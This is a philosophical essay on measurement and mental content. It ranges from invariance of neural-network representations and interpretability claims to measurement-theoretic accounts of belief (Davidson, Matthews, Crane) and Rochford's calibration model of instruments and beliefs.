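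According to Zhao and colleagues, mathematicians have proved that, for some kinds of network, these changes account for all the networks that compute the same function. If two networks use the S-shaped function tanh and compute the same function, then under certain conditions they differ only in the order of their units and the signs of some of them. ReLU networks can differ in other ways. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) gives the example of a unit that is never active, whose outgoing weights can take any value. For transformers, *Your Query Is My Key* (2026) credits Wang and Wang with a complete description of the function-preserving changes in standard designs.

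### Which claims about representations survive

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, apply the test of invariance to interpretability research. If a change that preserves the function alters some quantity computed from the activations, they argue, then the quantity belongs to one choice of weights and not to the model. Here is how some common claims fare, where each is about the layer that we change:

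| Claim | Reordering hidden units | Rescaling hidden ReLU units | Rotating the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seventh coordinate responds only to dogs | fails | survives | fails |
| Some single coordinate responds only to dogs | survives | survives | fails |
| Two directions are at right angles | survives | fails | survives |
| A linear probe can detect dogs | survives | survives | survives |

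It matters where in the network a researcher looks for content. Single units in a ReLU layer are a reasonable place to look, because we can't mix them together without changing the function, whereas we can mix single coordinates of the residual stream.

The parts of a transformer that match one token against another allow even more freedom. The network computes a list of numbers called a query for one token and a list called a key for each token it might attend to. It scores each match by multiplying the query and key entry by entry and adding the results. If the query is (2, 3) and two keys are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the scores are 2 and 3. If we adjust the weights so that the query becomes (2, 1) and the keys become (1, 0) and (1, 1), the scores stay the same, but the angle between the keys changes from 90 to 45 degrees. Yao and colleagues point out that KeyDiff, a method for saving memory,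 discards stored tokens according to the angles between their keys, so it could discard different tokens in two models that compute the same function. They dispute only that these angles can explain what the model computes, not that the method works.

They also warn against treating a probe's weights and a change to the activations as the same kind of thing just because a computer stores both as lists of numbers. In the alarm example, the temperature probe gives $a$ a weight of 100, and adding 0.1 to $a$ has the same effect as making the engine 10 degrees hotter. If we rescale the unit by ten, the probe's weight falls from 100 to 10, but the amount we have to add rises from 0.1 to 1.

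Karasan tested how much this matters in practice for a method of judging, from a language model's activations, whether a text contains the evidence needed to answer a question. Part of the method is parallel analysis, which estimates the number of separate patterns of variation in a dataset. It shuffles each column separately, which breaks any connection between columns, and counts the patterns that are stronger in the real data than in the shuffled data.

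Parallel analysis can count a different number of patterns after the activations are rotated, even though rotation keeps the points in the same arrangement. Suppose half of the activations are at (1, 0) and half at (−1, 0). Shuffling the values within each column leaves the strength of the pattern unchanged, so parallel analysis counts no patterns. If we rotate everything by 45 degrees, the points are at about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, −0.71). Now shuffling breaks the connection between the columns and roughly halves the strongest pattern, so with enough points parallel analysis counts one.

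Karasan applied five rotations to the residual stream of each of five small language models and adjusted the weights to compensate. On sample prompts, the rotated models produced the same text as the originals. Karasan then compared each rotated model with its original on three sets of questions, for 75 comparisons in all. In the median comparison, the number of patterns changed for 79% of the texts, and the decision about whether the text contained the evidence changed for 26%.

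To check whether chance explained some of this, Karasan repeated the analysis on four of the original models with a different random shuffle, and none of 1,200 decisions changed. Karasan also left out the step that rescales each coordinate, so that the rotation could not affect the strength of the patterns in the real data. The count still changed for 1,141 of 1,200 texts, which means that the changes came from the shuffled data.

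Karasan also tried two scores that rotation cannot affect, because they depend only on lengths and angles. Under rotation, they changed by less than one part in ten million. Given one text with the evidence and one without, the original method ranks them correctly about 70% of the time, and the two alternatives 70% and 71%. None of these scores was consistently better than checking the probability the model assigned to the right answer, so the study gives little reason to read activations for this task. But it shows that a researcher can remove this kind of arbitrariness with little loss of accuracy.

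Yao and colleagues accept the objection that a trained network's angles and thresholds are facts about that network, whatever other weights would have done. But they reply that a researcher who wants to make a more general claim has to show that the angles and thresholds are stable across training runs. I think the reply can go further for content. Someone monitoring a single alarm can rely on a threshold of 0.7, but I doubt that rescaling the unit would change what it represents, since each of its states would have the same causes as before and the same effect on the alarm.

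### Choosing what has to stay the same

That argument relies on causes and effects inside the network as well as on its outputs. This matters because some changes preserve the outputs while erasing what a layer has learned. In *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026) studied networks in which some layers can be reset to their untrained weights with almost no loss of accuracy. They used these networks to test alpha, a statistic that is supposed to show from the weights alone how well a layer has been trained. Rescaling leaves alpha unchanged, but resetting a layer often moved it far outside its supposedly healthy range of 2 to 6 while the network still performed well.

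That is a good argument against using alpha to predict performance, but not against saying that the layer represented something before the reset. If we count every change that preserves the outputs as only a change of description, we have to conclude that a trained layer and an untrained one differ only by convention. Two networks can also compute the same function by different steps. In a theory of content, we therefore have to specify which internal relations matter before we can determine which changes are admissible.

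Perrier proposes that anyone who claims to measure a property of an AI system should state the objects and relations they are measuring, the numbers they are using, the map between the two, and the transformations that leave its meaning unchanged. Stating these can reveal that there is no scale. If one model is better at coding and another at translation, perhaps neither is "at least as capable as" the other, and then no single number can represent how capable they are. Similarly, the alarm's activation is zero at both 10 and 15 degrees, so it doesn't preserve "hotter than" for a cold engine.

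Even where a scale exists, somebody had to choose the relations it is based on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the physicist Ernst Mach raised this problem for temperature. As liquids warm up, they expand at rates that are not proportional to each other, so two rises in temperature that look equal on one thermometer can look unequal on a thermometer that uses a different liquid. Mach concluded that there is no fact about which rises are equal until people choose a standard liquid. If he was right, a temperature difference that is twice another in Celsius is also twice as large in Fahrenheit only because both scales rely on the same choice.

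Realists about measurement reply that temperature has a structure of its own, which better instruments measure more accurately. Thermodynamics supports them, since it defines temperature without reference to any particular liquid. But that support comes from physics and cannot be derived from the uniqueness theorem. Luce and Suppes describe a case in the theory of choice where two scales for the same values are both ratio scales, even though one is not a multiple of the other. One comes from how people value gambles and the other from how they value receiving two things together. They write that the choice between the scales "depends on the question being asked".

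The same choice arises for the alarm's unit, whose activations track both the engine's temperature and the voltage on the wire. We can prove a uniqueness theorem for either reading when the car is working and the temperature is above 20 degrees. Each theorem leaves only the scale's zero and unit of measurement open, but neither gives us a reason to prefer temperature to voltage.

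## Attributing beliefs as a kind of measurement

Several philosophers have argued that we attribute beliefs to people much as we attribute weights to them. On this view, "Jones believes that rates will fall" works like "Jones weighs 150 pounds". The number identifies one of the weights Jones could have, without being inside Jones, because relations among numbers mirror relations among weights. Similarly, a belief report uses a proposition, which is what sentences with the same meaning have in common, to identify one of the states of mind Jones could be in. If the comparison holds, we can ask how much of a belief report is about Jones and how much comes from our choice of scale.

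### Sentences in place of numbers

Beliefs, desires, hopes and other states that we report with a "that" clause are called propositional attitudes. According to *Measurement-Theoretic Accounts of Propositional Attitudes* (2011), Paul Churchland, Hartry Field, Robert Stalnaker, Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson began comparing the attribution of these attitudes to measurement in the late 1970s and early 1980s.

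The measurement analogy appealed to people partly because it seemed to solve a problem about causes. Propositions are abstract objects, like numbers, and abstract objects don't cause anything. But Jones's belief that rates will fall may cause Jones to put off buying a house. Crane (1990) explains in *An Alleged Analogy between Numbers and Propositions* that this is puzzling if having a belief consists in being related to a proposition. Churchland, Field and Stalnaker pointed to physical quantities, which raise no such puzzle. If Jones breaks a chair by sitting on it, Jones's weight breaks the chair, and we use the number 150 only to specify that weight.

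In *What Is Present to the Mind?*, Davidson compares attributing beliefs to measuring weights. Davidson treats weights much as measurement theorists treat the lengths of rods. The facts are comparisons between objects, and numbers help us keep track of them. Davidson thinks our own sentences can play the same role for beliefs, because sentences and beliefs have the same kind of structure. The belief that everything is white entails that snow is white, and so does the sentence "everything is white". Beliefs and sentences are also both true or false depending on how the world is. An assignment of sentences to someone's beliefs can therefore be a structure-preserving map, even if the believer doesn't know the sentences. Davidson's example is Sebastian, who believes that Naples is north of San Francisco but knows no English.

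Churchland had hoped to do without abstract objects by reading "150 pounds" as an adverb describing how Jones weighs. Similarly, Jones would believe in a that-rates-will-fall way. Davidson objects that we would have to learn each such adverb separately, like a new word, whereas we can understand belief reports we have never heard before because we know the words in them. He concludes that the report relates Jones to a sentence, but that the belief itself is a state of Jones, not a relation to anything.

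### Beliefs without stored sentences

Davidson offered this as an analogy, and Robert Matthews turned it into a theory, first in an article, *The measure of mind* (1994), and then in a book of the same name (2007). In the book, Matthews argues against what he calls the Received View. On this view, for Jones to believe that rates will fall, Jones's brain must contain an explicit representation with that meaning, and this representation must play the right part in producing thought and behaviour. Supporters usually take such representations to be sentences in an inner language, the language of thought.

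Matthews thinks the grammar of belief reports has made this view look better supported than it is. A report relates a believer to a proposition, so people may infer that something in the believer's head corresponds to the proposition. By the same reasoning, everything that has a weight would have a number inside it. The philosopher Ramiro Glauer argues more generally that we can use propositions to reason about psychological states even if propositions play no role in anyone's psychology.

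With grammar set aside, the case for stored sentences has to rest on evidence about how people think. Matthews looks for such evidence in research on how people process language and make deductions, and argues that the view lacks the theoretical and empirical support its defenders claim.

If belief reports don't describe stored sentences, they must measure something else, which Matthews calls "intentional aptitudes". We can think of an aptitude as a readiness to act and reason in certain ways. Someone who believes that rates will fall is ready to delay borrowing, to be surprised by a rise, and to conclude that house prices may go up. Aptitudes are related to one another through what they lead people to think and do, and the relations among the propositions we use to report them mirror those relations. The book informally sketches a representation theorem for this mapping from aptitudes to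 propositions. It also discusses uniqueness, which here is the question of when two reports attribute the same attitude.

On this account, saying that Jones has a belief does not imply that he has stored a sentence. People who walk into a kitchen believe that the floor will hold them, even if nothing in their brains represents this explicitly. Likewise, the engine alarm sounds above 90 degrees without storing that number.

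The best argument for stored sentences is that our thoughts cause one another in ways that follow the logic of their contents. If Jones believes that prices will rise if rates fall, and comes to believe that rates will fall, Jones will probably come to believe that prices will rise. A system that stores sentences and manipulates them according to their form, as a computer can, would explain this. The comparison with measurement partly answers the argument. A 2-kilo bag and a 3-kilo bag together balance a 5-kilo bag, so weights follow the rules of arithmetic even though the bags contain no numerals and don't calculate anything. However, physicists can explain why weights add up, and we also need an explanation of why beliefs follow logic. The measurement account allows explanations other than stored sentences but doesn't supply one.

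### When two interpretations are two scales

Davidson also used the comparison to make Quine's conclusions less alarming. He agreed with Quine that very different interpretations can fit everything a speaker says and does. John Searle and Jerry Fodor rejected this claim because they thought it would make thoughts unreal. Davidson replied that nobody thinks the air's temperature is unreal just because it is both 32 degrees Fahrenheit and 0 degrees Celsius. If two interpretations differ only in that way, both can be true. Quine's indeterminacy, the most serious charge against content, would then be a matter of convention, which is the mildest charge.

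The choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit is harmless because we know the formula that links them and what it leaves unchanged. *Linguistic Practice and Its Discontents* (George, 2004) quotes Davidson's remark that, once we give up the myth of meanings, the legitimate question is "what is invariant". So we should ask what links two rival interpretations and what stays the same when we switch between them.

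Davidson's own example passes this test. On the usual interpretation, "Rome" refers to Rome and "is a city in Italy" applies to cities in Italy. On a rival interpretation, "Rome" refers to the area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" applies to areas 100 miles south of cities in Italy. "Rome is a city in Italy" is then true if the area 100 miles south of Rome is 100 miles south of an Italian city, which is the case exactly when Rome is a city in Italy. Moving everything 100 miles south is a permutation like the one in Putnam's argument, and it changes neither the conditions under which each sentence is true nor which sentences follow from which.

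We have to use one interpretation at a time. If we take "Rome" from the usual interpretation and the rest of the sentence from the rival one, we get the wrong condition, namely that Rome is 100 miles south of an Italian city. Similarly, an engine that warms from 30 to 60 °C will seem to have cooled if we record the first temperature as 86 °F and forget to convert the second.

One might object that people who use the word "Rome" have visited Rome or heard from those who have, whereas the area 100 miles to the south is open sea and has had very little effect on how anyone uses the word. Davidson answers that words are only used in sentences, so the evidence for an interpretation must concern whole sentences. But he also holds that the history of how someone learned a word helps determine what it means. If a correct interpretation must match each word to the thing that shaped its use, the rival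 interpretation is wrong, rather than just a different scale. The interpretation then has to preserve one more relation, which leaves fewer admissible transformations, just as a real zero does when we replace Celsius with kelvins.

Another of Davidson's examples fits the comparison less well. He often called things green when other people called them blue, and the difference was consistent. Perhaps he had false beliefs about their colours, or perhaps his beliefs were true and he used the words slightly differently. We can adopt either account if we adjust our interpretation of his other beliefs and words to compensate. He calls the same things green on both accounts, but his remarks about colour are false on one and true on the other.

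Kirk Ludwig and Ernest Lepore object that equally well-supported interpretations can't all be true, whereas Celsius and Fahrenheit readings of the same temperature can. Rogonyan (2016), in *Measuring the Mental*, replies that they confuse indeterminacy with underdetermination, because they assume from the start that only one interpretation can be correct. Rogonyan suggests that the two accounts of Davidson's colour words attribute different languages to him. "That is green" can be true in one language and false in another, just as "It is 70 degrees in here" can be true in Fahrenheit and false in Celsius.

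This reply works for the words but not for the beliefs. On one account Davidson was mistaken about the colour of a sofa, and on the other he wasn't. Switching between temperature scales never makes a correct belief about the weather mistaken. There may be no fact about which account is right when the sofa is turquoise, but the example has the same form as the disjunction problem, where a state caused by a cow at night is wrong if it represents "horse" and right if it represents "horse or cow at night". If these were just two scales, the difference between being right and being wrong would be no more real than the difference between 32°F and 0°C. The analogy therefore only lets us refuse to treat the disjunction problem as a problem, without solving it.

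Davidson concedes in *Indeterminism and Antirealism* that the analogy is imperfect for another reason. Two people can agree on the properties of numbers before they measure anything, but they can't agree on how to interpret their own sentences before they use them to interpret other people, because reaching that agreement would require interpreting each other. Davidson concludes that there is no standard of interpretation beyond our interpretations of one another.

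### Beliefs that come in degrees

Decision theory assigns both propositions and numbers to attitudes. The numbers are a probability for how strongly someone believes something and a value for how much they want it. The philosopher Eli Dresner has asked how the two assignments are related. He had already proposed, in *A Measurement Theoretic Account of Propositions* (2006), understanding propositions themselves in terms of measurement. He later extended the approach into a single account of what people's words mean, what they believe and how they act, combining the representational theory of measurement with the statistician Leonard Savage's decision theory.

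The choice of decision theory affects which facts about belief survive a change of scale. In a version due to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, we start from how a person ranks possible pieces of news, from the most to the least welcome. Suppose that Jones would like rates to fall. Here are two ways to assign numbers to Jones's attitudes:

| | Probability that rates fall | Value of a fall | Value of no fall |
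|---|---|---|---|
| First assignment | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| Second assignment | 0.75 | 0.67 | −2 |

Both give an overall expected value of zero, and both rank a fall above no news and no news above no fall. The agreement extends to every other piece of news. If the first assignment gives a possible world the probability $p$ and the value $v$, let the second give it

$$p^* = p\left(1 + \tfrac{v}{2}\right), \qquad v^* = \frac{v}{1 + \tfrac{v}{2}},$$

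where every $v$ is above −2. The product of probability and value is the same in both assignments, because $p^*v^* = pv$. If a piece of news $X$ has the expected value $V$ in the first assignment, adding up over all the worlds where $X$ is true gives it the expected value $V/(1 + V/2)$ in the second. That number rises whenever $V$ rises, so the ranking never changes.

We therefore have a known formula and a clear invariant, as we do for Celsius and Fahrenheit. But on the first assignment Jones is undecided about whether rates will fall, while on the second Jones is fairly confident that they will. If Jones's ranking were all there was to measure, there would be no fact about whether Jones believes that rates will fall.

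Savage's theory leaves less freedom because it starts from choices among bets and assumes that a prize is worth the same to Jones whatever happens to rates. We can then offer Jones a choice between $10 if rates fall and $10 if a fair coin lands heads. Jones will be indifferent if Jones's probability of a fall is 0.5, but will choose the bet on rates if it is 0.75. Savage showed that suitable preferences determine a unique set of probabilities and leave only the zero and the unit of the values open. But the result depends on the assumption about prizes, and Jones's choices alone can't confirm that assumption. Perhaps $10 is worth more to Jones when rates are high and the mortgage is expensive.

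### Whether a proposition is like a number

Crane argues that the comparison fails because nothing in attributing beliefs corresponds to choosing a unit. A bag of sugar weighs 2.2 pounds or 1 kilo, and neither number is more correct, but relating Alf to a different proposition would attribute a different belief to him. "Snow is white" and "la neige est blanche" express the same proposition, so although choosing a language to report Alf's belief is something like choosing a unit, it doesn't change which proposition he is related to. Crane compares having a belief to being a son, because each son has one particular father regardless of any choice of scale. This suggests to Crane that believing is a genuine relation to a proposition, and that we still have to explain how such a relation can cause anything.

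Joseph Melia replied that some theories of propositions leave us with an arbitrary choice. If Fred believes that Ann loves Bob, we can identify the proposition with the ordered list ⟨Ann, loves, Bob⟩ or with ⟨loves, Ann, Bob⟩. These are different objects, but Fred's belief is the same whichever we choose. *Propositions and Attitudinal Objects* (2013) raises the same difficulty for the view that a proposition is a set of possible circumstances, since we could equally well identify it with a function that assigns "true" to those circumstances.

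Crane (1992), in *Numbers and Propositions*, accepts the examples but denies that they matter. He argues that both lists play the same role because they are true in the same circumstances and represent the world in the same way. Mathematicians can likewise identify the number 3 with different sets, but whichever set they pick, they still have to choose between pounds and kilos to say what the sugar weighs. Describing Fred's belief requires no such further choice after we have picked a list.

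Crane seems right that a proposition is less like the number 2.2 than like the weight that both 2.2 pounds and 1 kilo describe. But this doesn't show that believing is a genuine relation. Counting seven people in a room also involves no choice of unit, but the number seven has no effect on how crowded the room is. So an attitude could correspond to just one proposition without being a relation to it in any sense that raises the problem of how a proposition could have effects.

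Crane also says that we normally distinguish beliefs by their truth conditions. By that standard, the two interpretations of "Rome is a city in Italy" attribute the same belief, as Davidson claims. The two accounts of Davidson's colour words attribute different beliefs, because "that is green" has different truth conditions on each. Crane's objection therefore counts only against the colour example, the weaker of Davidson's two examples.

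### Whether the beliefs are real

Critics sometimes suspect that theories of this kind turn beliefs into useful fictions. In *Interpretivism and the Meaning of Mental State Ascriptions*, Slors describes a common reading of interpretivism, the view that people's mental states depend on how we can interpret their behaviour. On that reading, mental states don't really exist, but attributing them is useful.

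Davidson and Matthews both treat attributing beliefs as a kind of measurement, which presupposes that there is something to measure. Davidson compares choosing between two correct interpretations to giving a yardstick's length as one yard or as 36 inches, which are the same length. Matthews takes belief reports to represent internal states that affect what people do.

Dennett made the opposite complaint, that Davidson makes beliefs too real. He thinks two ways of attributing beliefs to someone could differ enough to lead to different predictions without anything showing which beliefs the person really has. Davidson replies that we can't predict anything from attributions without a theory of how beliefs lead to action, and that the same attributions can support different predictions when combined with different theories. This is fair, but we can hold the theory fixed. If the two sets of attributions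 then lead to different predictions, the person's later behaviour will count against at least one of them, so this is a case of underdetermination. Dennett needs a case in which the two sets are wrong equally often but on different occasions. Such cases probably exist, and two temperature scales are a poor model for them.

Green (1999) argues in *Attitude ascription's affinity to measurement* that if attributing attitudes is like measuring, only what all the equally good schemes have in common is real. That excludes the relation to a proposition and, in Green's view, belief and desire themselves, which may be products of the scheme we use. Jones's attitudes to interest rates show how that could happen, because the two assignments agree about Jones's preferences but disagree about what Jones believes. Anyone who wants to treat beliefs as real has to find a fact about Jones, beyond those preferences,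 that a good scheme must also preserve. Matthews's internal states could provide one if the state that makes Jones confident differs from the one that makes Jones hopeful.

### Knowing one's own mind

People usually know what they believe without looking for evidence. The Received View seems to explain this easily, since it holds that the believer has access to an inner object that carries the content. But if a proposition is only something that other people use to track Jones's state, it may seem that Jones could fail to know what Jones believes.

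Hilary Putnam imagined a planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but is a different substance, which Davidson calls "twater". People there who say "water" are thinking about twater, even if nobody on either planet can tell the two liquids apart. Putnam concluded that people on both planets don't fully know what they think. Davidson replies that this follows only if knowing what you think means recognising the object that others use to describe your thought. In his view, someone on Earth who believes that there is water in the glass also believes, correctly, that this is what they believe. They would need to be able to tell water from twater only if their thought consisted in picking out one of the two and holding it before the mind.

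A more direct objection is that even if I can't rule out strange interpretations of other people, I know that by "Rome" I mean Rome and not an area of sea. Davidson agrees that I know this, but it shows only that I can't swap "Rome" and "the area 100 miles south of Rome" in my own sentences. The rival interpretation doesn't allow that swap either, because it takes both phrases to refer to places 100 miles further south. Davidson thinks the two interpretations attribute the same thoughts to me, so I don't lack self-knowledge if I don't know which one is right.

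Davidson offers an explanation of why people are usually right about their own beliefs. Suppose Jones sincerely says "rates will fall" and understands the words. Then Jones knows what Jones believes, but a listener still has to work out what Jones means. Jones could misunderstand an occasional word, but Davidson thinks it makes no sense to suppose that speakers are generally wrong about what their own words mean, because nobody could then interpret them. This explanation applies only to creatures that have a language. Quine was willing to say that a cat believes its food is ready, but even if he is right, the cat cannot tell us anything that would support the attribution.

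## Content as the calibration of an instrument

Davidson and Matthews compare a person who attributes a belief to someone taking a measurement. Fred Dretske instead compared the believer to the measuring instrument. A belief is like the position of a pointer on a gauge, and asking what it represents is like asking what the gauge measures. A gauge doesn't need a language, so the comparison can apply to cats and engine alarms as well as people.

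Dretske distinguished what a gauge's state depends on from what the gauge has the function of indicating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a column of mercury in a glass tube. Its height can depend on both air temperature and air pressure, so people can use it as a thermometer or as a pressure gauge. The physics is the same in both uses, but the column's function affects what can make its reading wrong. If its function is to indicate temperature, for example, a change in pressure can cause an error.

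### Targets and reflections

Rochford (2013), in *Agent and Environment*, turns the comparison into a formal model of calibration, which is how the states of an instrument line up with the states of what it measures. (In machine learning, the word usually means that a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy.)

The model starts with a set $D$ of device states, such as the possible heights of a mercury column, and a set $W$ of states of the rest of the world. Rochford divides $W$ into cells, one for each state of the system that the device measures. If the system is an engine, one cell contains every state in $W$ in which the engine is at 100 degrees. We also need a distance $\sigma$ between cells, which for an engine can be the difference in temperature.

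The target of a device state $d$, written $\mathrm{TARG}(d)$, is the state of the system that $d$ is supposed to indicate. Rochford says we can think of it as what $d$ represents. The reflection of $d$, written $\mathrm{REF}(d)$, is the set of all world states compatible with the device being in $d$. If the reflection lies entirely inside the target, $d$ is perfectly calibrated, because the device is in $d$ only when the system is in the target state.

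Few instruments are that good, and how well they work depends on the circumstances. Let $\mathrm{REF}_b(d)$ be the state of the system when the device is in $d$ and the background conditions are $b$. Then $d$ is accurate relative to $b$ if

$$\sigma\big(\mathrm{TARG}(d),\, \mathrm{REF}_b(d)\big)$$

is small. It is reliable if it is accurate under a wide range of background conditions. Early thermometers were accurate only within a narrow range of air pressures. Sealing the liquid inside a glass tube made them more reliable, because the pressure outside then mattered less.

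Rochford also defines the relative calibration of two states, $d$ and $d^*$. It is better the smaller the value of

$$\Big|\,\sigma\big(\mathrm{REF}_b(d), \mathrm{REF}_b(d^*)\big) - \sigma\big(\mathrm{TARG}(d), \mathrm{TARG}(d^*)\big)\Big|.$$

This measure compares the actual distance between two system states with the distance there should be between them. If both states are perfectly accurate, the value is zero. It can also be zero when both are wrong, as on a good thermometer with its "0" marked in the wrong place.

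### An alarm with a faulty sensor

The engine alarm shows how this can happen. Suppose its sensor reads 0.5 volts too high, so that it gives $0.05T + 0.5$ volts when the engine is at $T$ degrees. The activation of the hidden unit is then $0.01T - 0.1$ instead of $0.01T - 0.2$. If the targets are the temperatures at which each activation would occur with a good sensor, we get:

| Activation | Target | Actual temperature | Error |
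|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100 °C | 90 °C | 10 degrees |
| 0.6 | 80 °C | 70 °C | 10 degrees |
| Difference between the two | 20 degrees | 20 degrees | none |

Each state indicates a temperature 10 degrees too high, but the differences between states are still correct. The error still matters, because the alarm now sounds whenever the engine is above 80 degrees instead of 90.

Other faults do disturb relative calibration. If the sensor gave 0.04 volts per degree instead of 0.05, an activation of 0.8 would occur at 125 degrees and one of 0.6 at 100. The errors would be 25 and 20 degrees, and the two temperatures would be 25 degrees apart instead of 20.

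Rochford's measure misses one serious kind of fault, because distances have no direction. If an activation of 0.8 occurred at 70 degrees and one of 0.6 at 90, the temperatures would still be 20 degrees apart. The two states would count as perfectly calibrated relative to each other, even though the higher activation went with the cooler engine. So relative calibration is a requirement on structure, and it has the weakness Newman found in such requirements. We can shift all the temperatures by the same amount, or reverse their order, without changing the distances.

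### From thermometers to beliefs

Rochford is mainly interested in how people learn, and three ways of using a thermometer show why calibration matters for learning. You might take a Celsius thermometer outside and find that it is 13 degrees. You might look at a thermometer marked with both scales and see that 55 °F is about 13 °C. Or you might take a Celsius and a Fahrenheit thermometer outside, read both, and learn the same conversion.

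The information seems to have come from the environment when you measured the air, and from the instrument when you looked at the markings. Neither description fits the pair of thermometers. What you learned from them would be true in any weather, but you could learn it only because they were well calibrated relative to each other in the conditions outside.

Rochford noticed something similar in his own case. Growing up in Australia, he learned to judge the temperature in Celsius by how the air felt, and after moving to the United States he learned to do the same in Fahrenheit. One autumn day he judged that it was about 55 °F, then that it was about 13 °C, and so learned how the scales correspond. If an illness had distorted his sense of temperature, both judgements could have been wrong about the weather, but he would still have got the conversion right.

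Beliefs differ from thermometer readings in two ways that complicate the model. They can be about any time, and a person has many of them at once. Rochford therefore makes the target of a belief a set of possible worlds, namely those in which the belief is true. Its reflection is the set of worlds in which the person could have that belief. To measure how far one set $p$ is from another set $q$, he uses

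$$\omega(p, q) = \sup_{w \in p}\ \inf_{w' \in q}\ \omega(w, w').$$

To get the distance from $p$ to $q$, we find the distance from each world in $p$ to the nearest world in $q$ and take the largest. Suppose that worlds differ only in the temperature of an engine. The distance from "between 90 and 100 degrees" to "exactly 95 degrees" is 5, because an engine at 90 or 100 is 5 degrees away from 95. In the other direction the distance is zero, because an engine at exactly 95 degrees is between 90 and 100. The distance is always zero when the first claim entails the second. A belief is accurate in given conditions if the distance from its reflection to its target is small.

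Beliefs can fit together well and still be false, just as thermometer readings can be correctly spaced but all too high. Beliefs can also fail to fit together without the believer being able to notice. The philosopher Saul Kripke imagined Pierre, who hears in France that "Londres" is pretty and later, living in London, decides that London is not pretty, without realising that the two names refer to the same city. The targets of his two beliefs don't overlap, since London can't be both pretty and not pretty, but their reflections do, since he has both beliefs at once. Rochford represents such a person as having several fragments, each a group of beliefs that are perfectly calibrated relative to one another. Pierre has reasoned well from what he was told and what he saw, so Rochford concludes that rational people don't all share one pattern of relative calibration.

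### Misrepresentation as a matter of degree

In this model, misrepresentation is the distance between the target of a unit's activation and the actual temperature. The alarm's unit is wrong by 10 degrees when the sensor reads 0.5 volts high. During the earlier short circuit it was wrong by 35, because the target of its activation was 95 degrees and the engine was at 60. The short-circuit error is three and a half times the sensor error in both Celsius and Fahrenheit.

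In *The Measure Of Meaning*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, Pollon (2007) argues that all representation is like measurement. The concepts we apply to things, like the measurements we make of them, are almost never exactly right. Even careful comparisons of length can conflict. We may find no difference between a first rod and a second, or between the first and a third, and then find that the third is longer than the second.

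Pollon takes another example from his supervisor, the philosopher Chris Eliasmith. Suppose you look at a black dog in good light for three minutes. If someone then asks about its colour, you will correctly say that it was black and not white, but if they show you samples of slightly different blacks, you will eventually pick the wrong one. If any error makes a representation wrong, you misrepresented the dog, and people hardly ever represent anything correctly. Pollon thinks it is better to say that you represented the colour accurately to one degree of precision and inaccurately to a finer one. It would be hard to justify a cut-off for misrepresentation, because we would have to explain why, for example, an accuracy of 0.5 is enough and 0.49999 is not.

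That seems right about accuracy, but Pollon also claims that degrees solve the disjunction problem. If someone mistakes a cat in poor light for a dog, Pollon has to explain why the person's mental state represents "dog" and not "dog, or cat in poor light".

Following Eliasmith, Pollon holds that a state represents whatever it has the highest statistical dependence with across all conditions. When a person mistakes a cat for a dog in poor light, their dog state therefore still represents dogs. In poor light the cat may have a higher dependence with the person's dog state than with their cat state, which explains the mistake. But across all conditions the cat's highest dependence is with the cat state, so Pollon denies that the dog state also represents this cat.

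In this answer, the statistical rule determines what the unit represents. The alarm's error during the short circuit is 35 degrees if the unit represents temperature, but zero if it represents voltage or "95 degrees, or a short circuit". Treating accuracy as graded doesn't help us choose among these possibilities.

It also isn't obvious how to measure distance outside physics. Mistaking a fox for a dog may be a smaller error than mistaking a cat for one if we go by appearance, but a larger error if we go by which animals make good pets. We have to choose a measure of distance before we can say how badly the dog state misrepresents the cat.

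### Fixing the sensor or changing the target

An engineer can find a reflection by experiment. If she heats the engine with the faulty sensor attached and records the activation, she will find that 0.8 occurs at 90 degrees. But she cannot learn from any number of recordings that 0.8 is *supposed* to occur at 100, because that figure came from the assumption that the sensor should have given $0.05T$ volts. Rochford's model takes the target as an input, so we cannot use the model to calculate it.

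This means that there are two ways to correct a badly calibrated instrument. If somebody has marked "0" in the wrong place on a thermometer, we can repaint the marks. Similarly, we can replace the alarm's sensor, or we can leave it alone and say that an activation of 0.8 represents 90 degrees. Here is how three possible targets for that activation fare:

| Target of an activation of 0.8 | Error with the 0.5-volt fault | Error after the sensor is replaced |
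|---|---|---|
| The engine is at 100 °C | 10 degrees | none |
| The engine is at 90 °C | none | 10 degrees |
| The wire carries 5 volts | none | none |

If the target is 90 degrees, replacing the sensor makes the unit inaccurate. That sounds absurd only because we already think of the 0.5 volts as a fault. What counts as a fault depends on the target, so we can't use a list of faults to determine the target. The choice between 90 and 100 degrees isn't a convention either, because it changes when the unit is right.

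Rochford says in a footnote that he has left open how a belief's calibration is connected to its content. That is reasonable in an account of learning, which can take for granted that beliefs have contents. The model therefore explains what being right or wrong consists in once a state has a content, but not what gives it that content. Reflections narrow the choice a little. The temperature of the Moon is a poor candidate for the target of the alarm's unit, because the unit's activation has nothing to do with it. But the activation is related to both temperature and voltage, so reflections don't settle which of them is the target.

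### How people calibrated the first thermometers

Even the reflection is harder to observe than the example suggests, because the engineer needs another thermometer to measure the engine's temperature. According to Instrumentation & Measurement Magazine, engineers normally calibrate a temperature sensor with objects whose temperatures they already know. Somebody must have measured those objects too, but the people who made the first thermometers had no earlier ones to rely on.

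In *Inventing Temperature*, the philosopher and historian Hasok Chang describes how scientists dealt with this. According to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026), they had to decide what could count as a fixed point, how to compare different instruments, and how to extend the scale to temperatures at which familiar thermometers stopped working. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each workman marked his thermometers by his own standard.

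Fixed points, such as melting ice and boiling water, gave all thermometers the same 0 and 100, but did not determine the readings in between. When a mercury thermometer read 50 degrees, an alcohol thermometer read 44 and a water thermometer read 26. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book, describes what Chang calls the problem of nomic measurement. We want to know a quantity $X$, such as temperature, but can observe only another quantity $Y$, such as the height of a liquid. We therefore need a law $X = f(Y)$, but to test it we would already have to know $X$.

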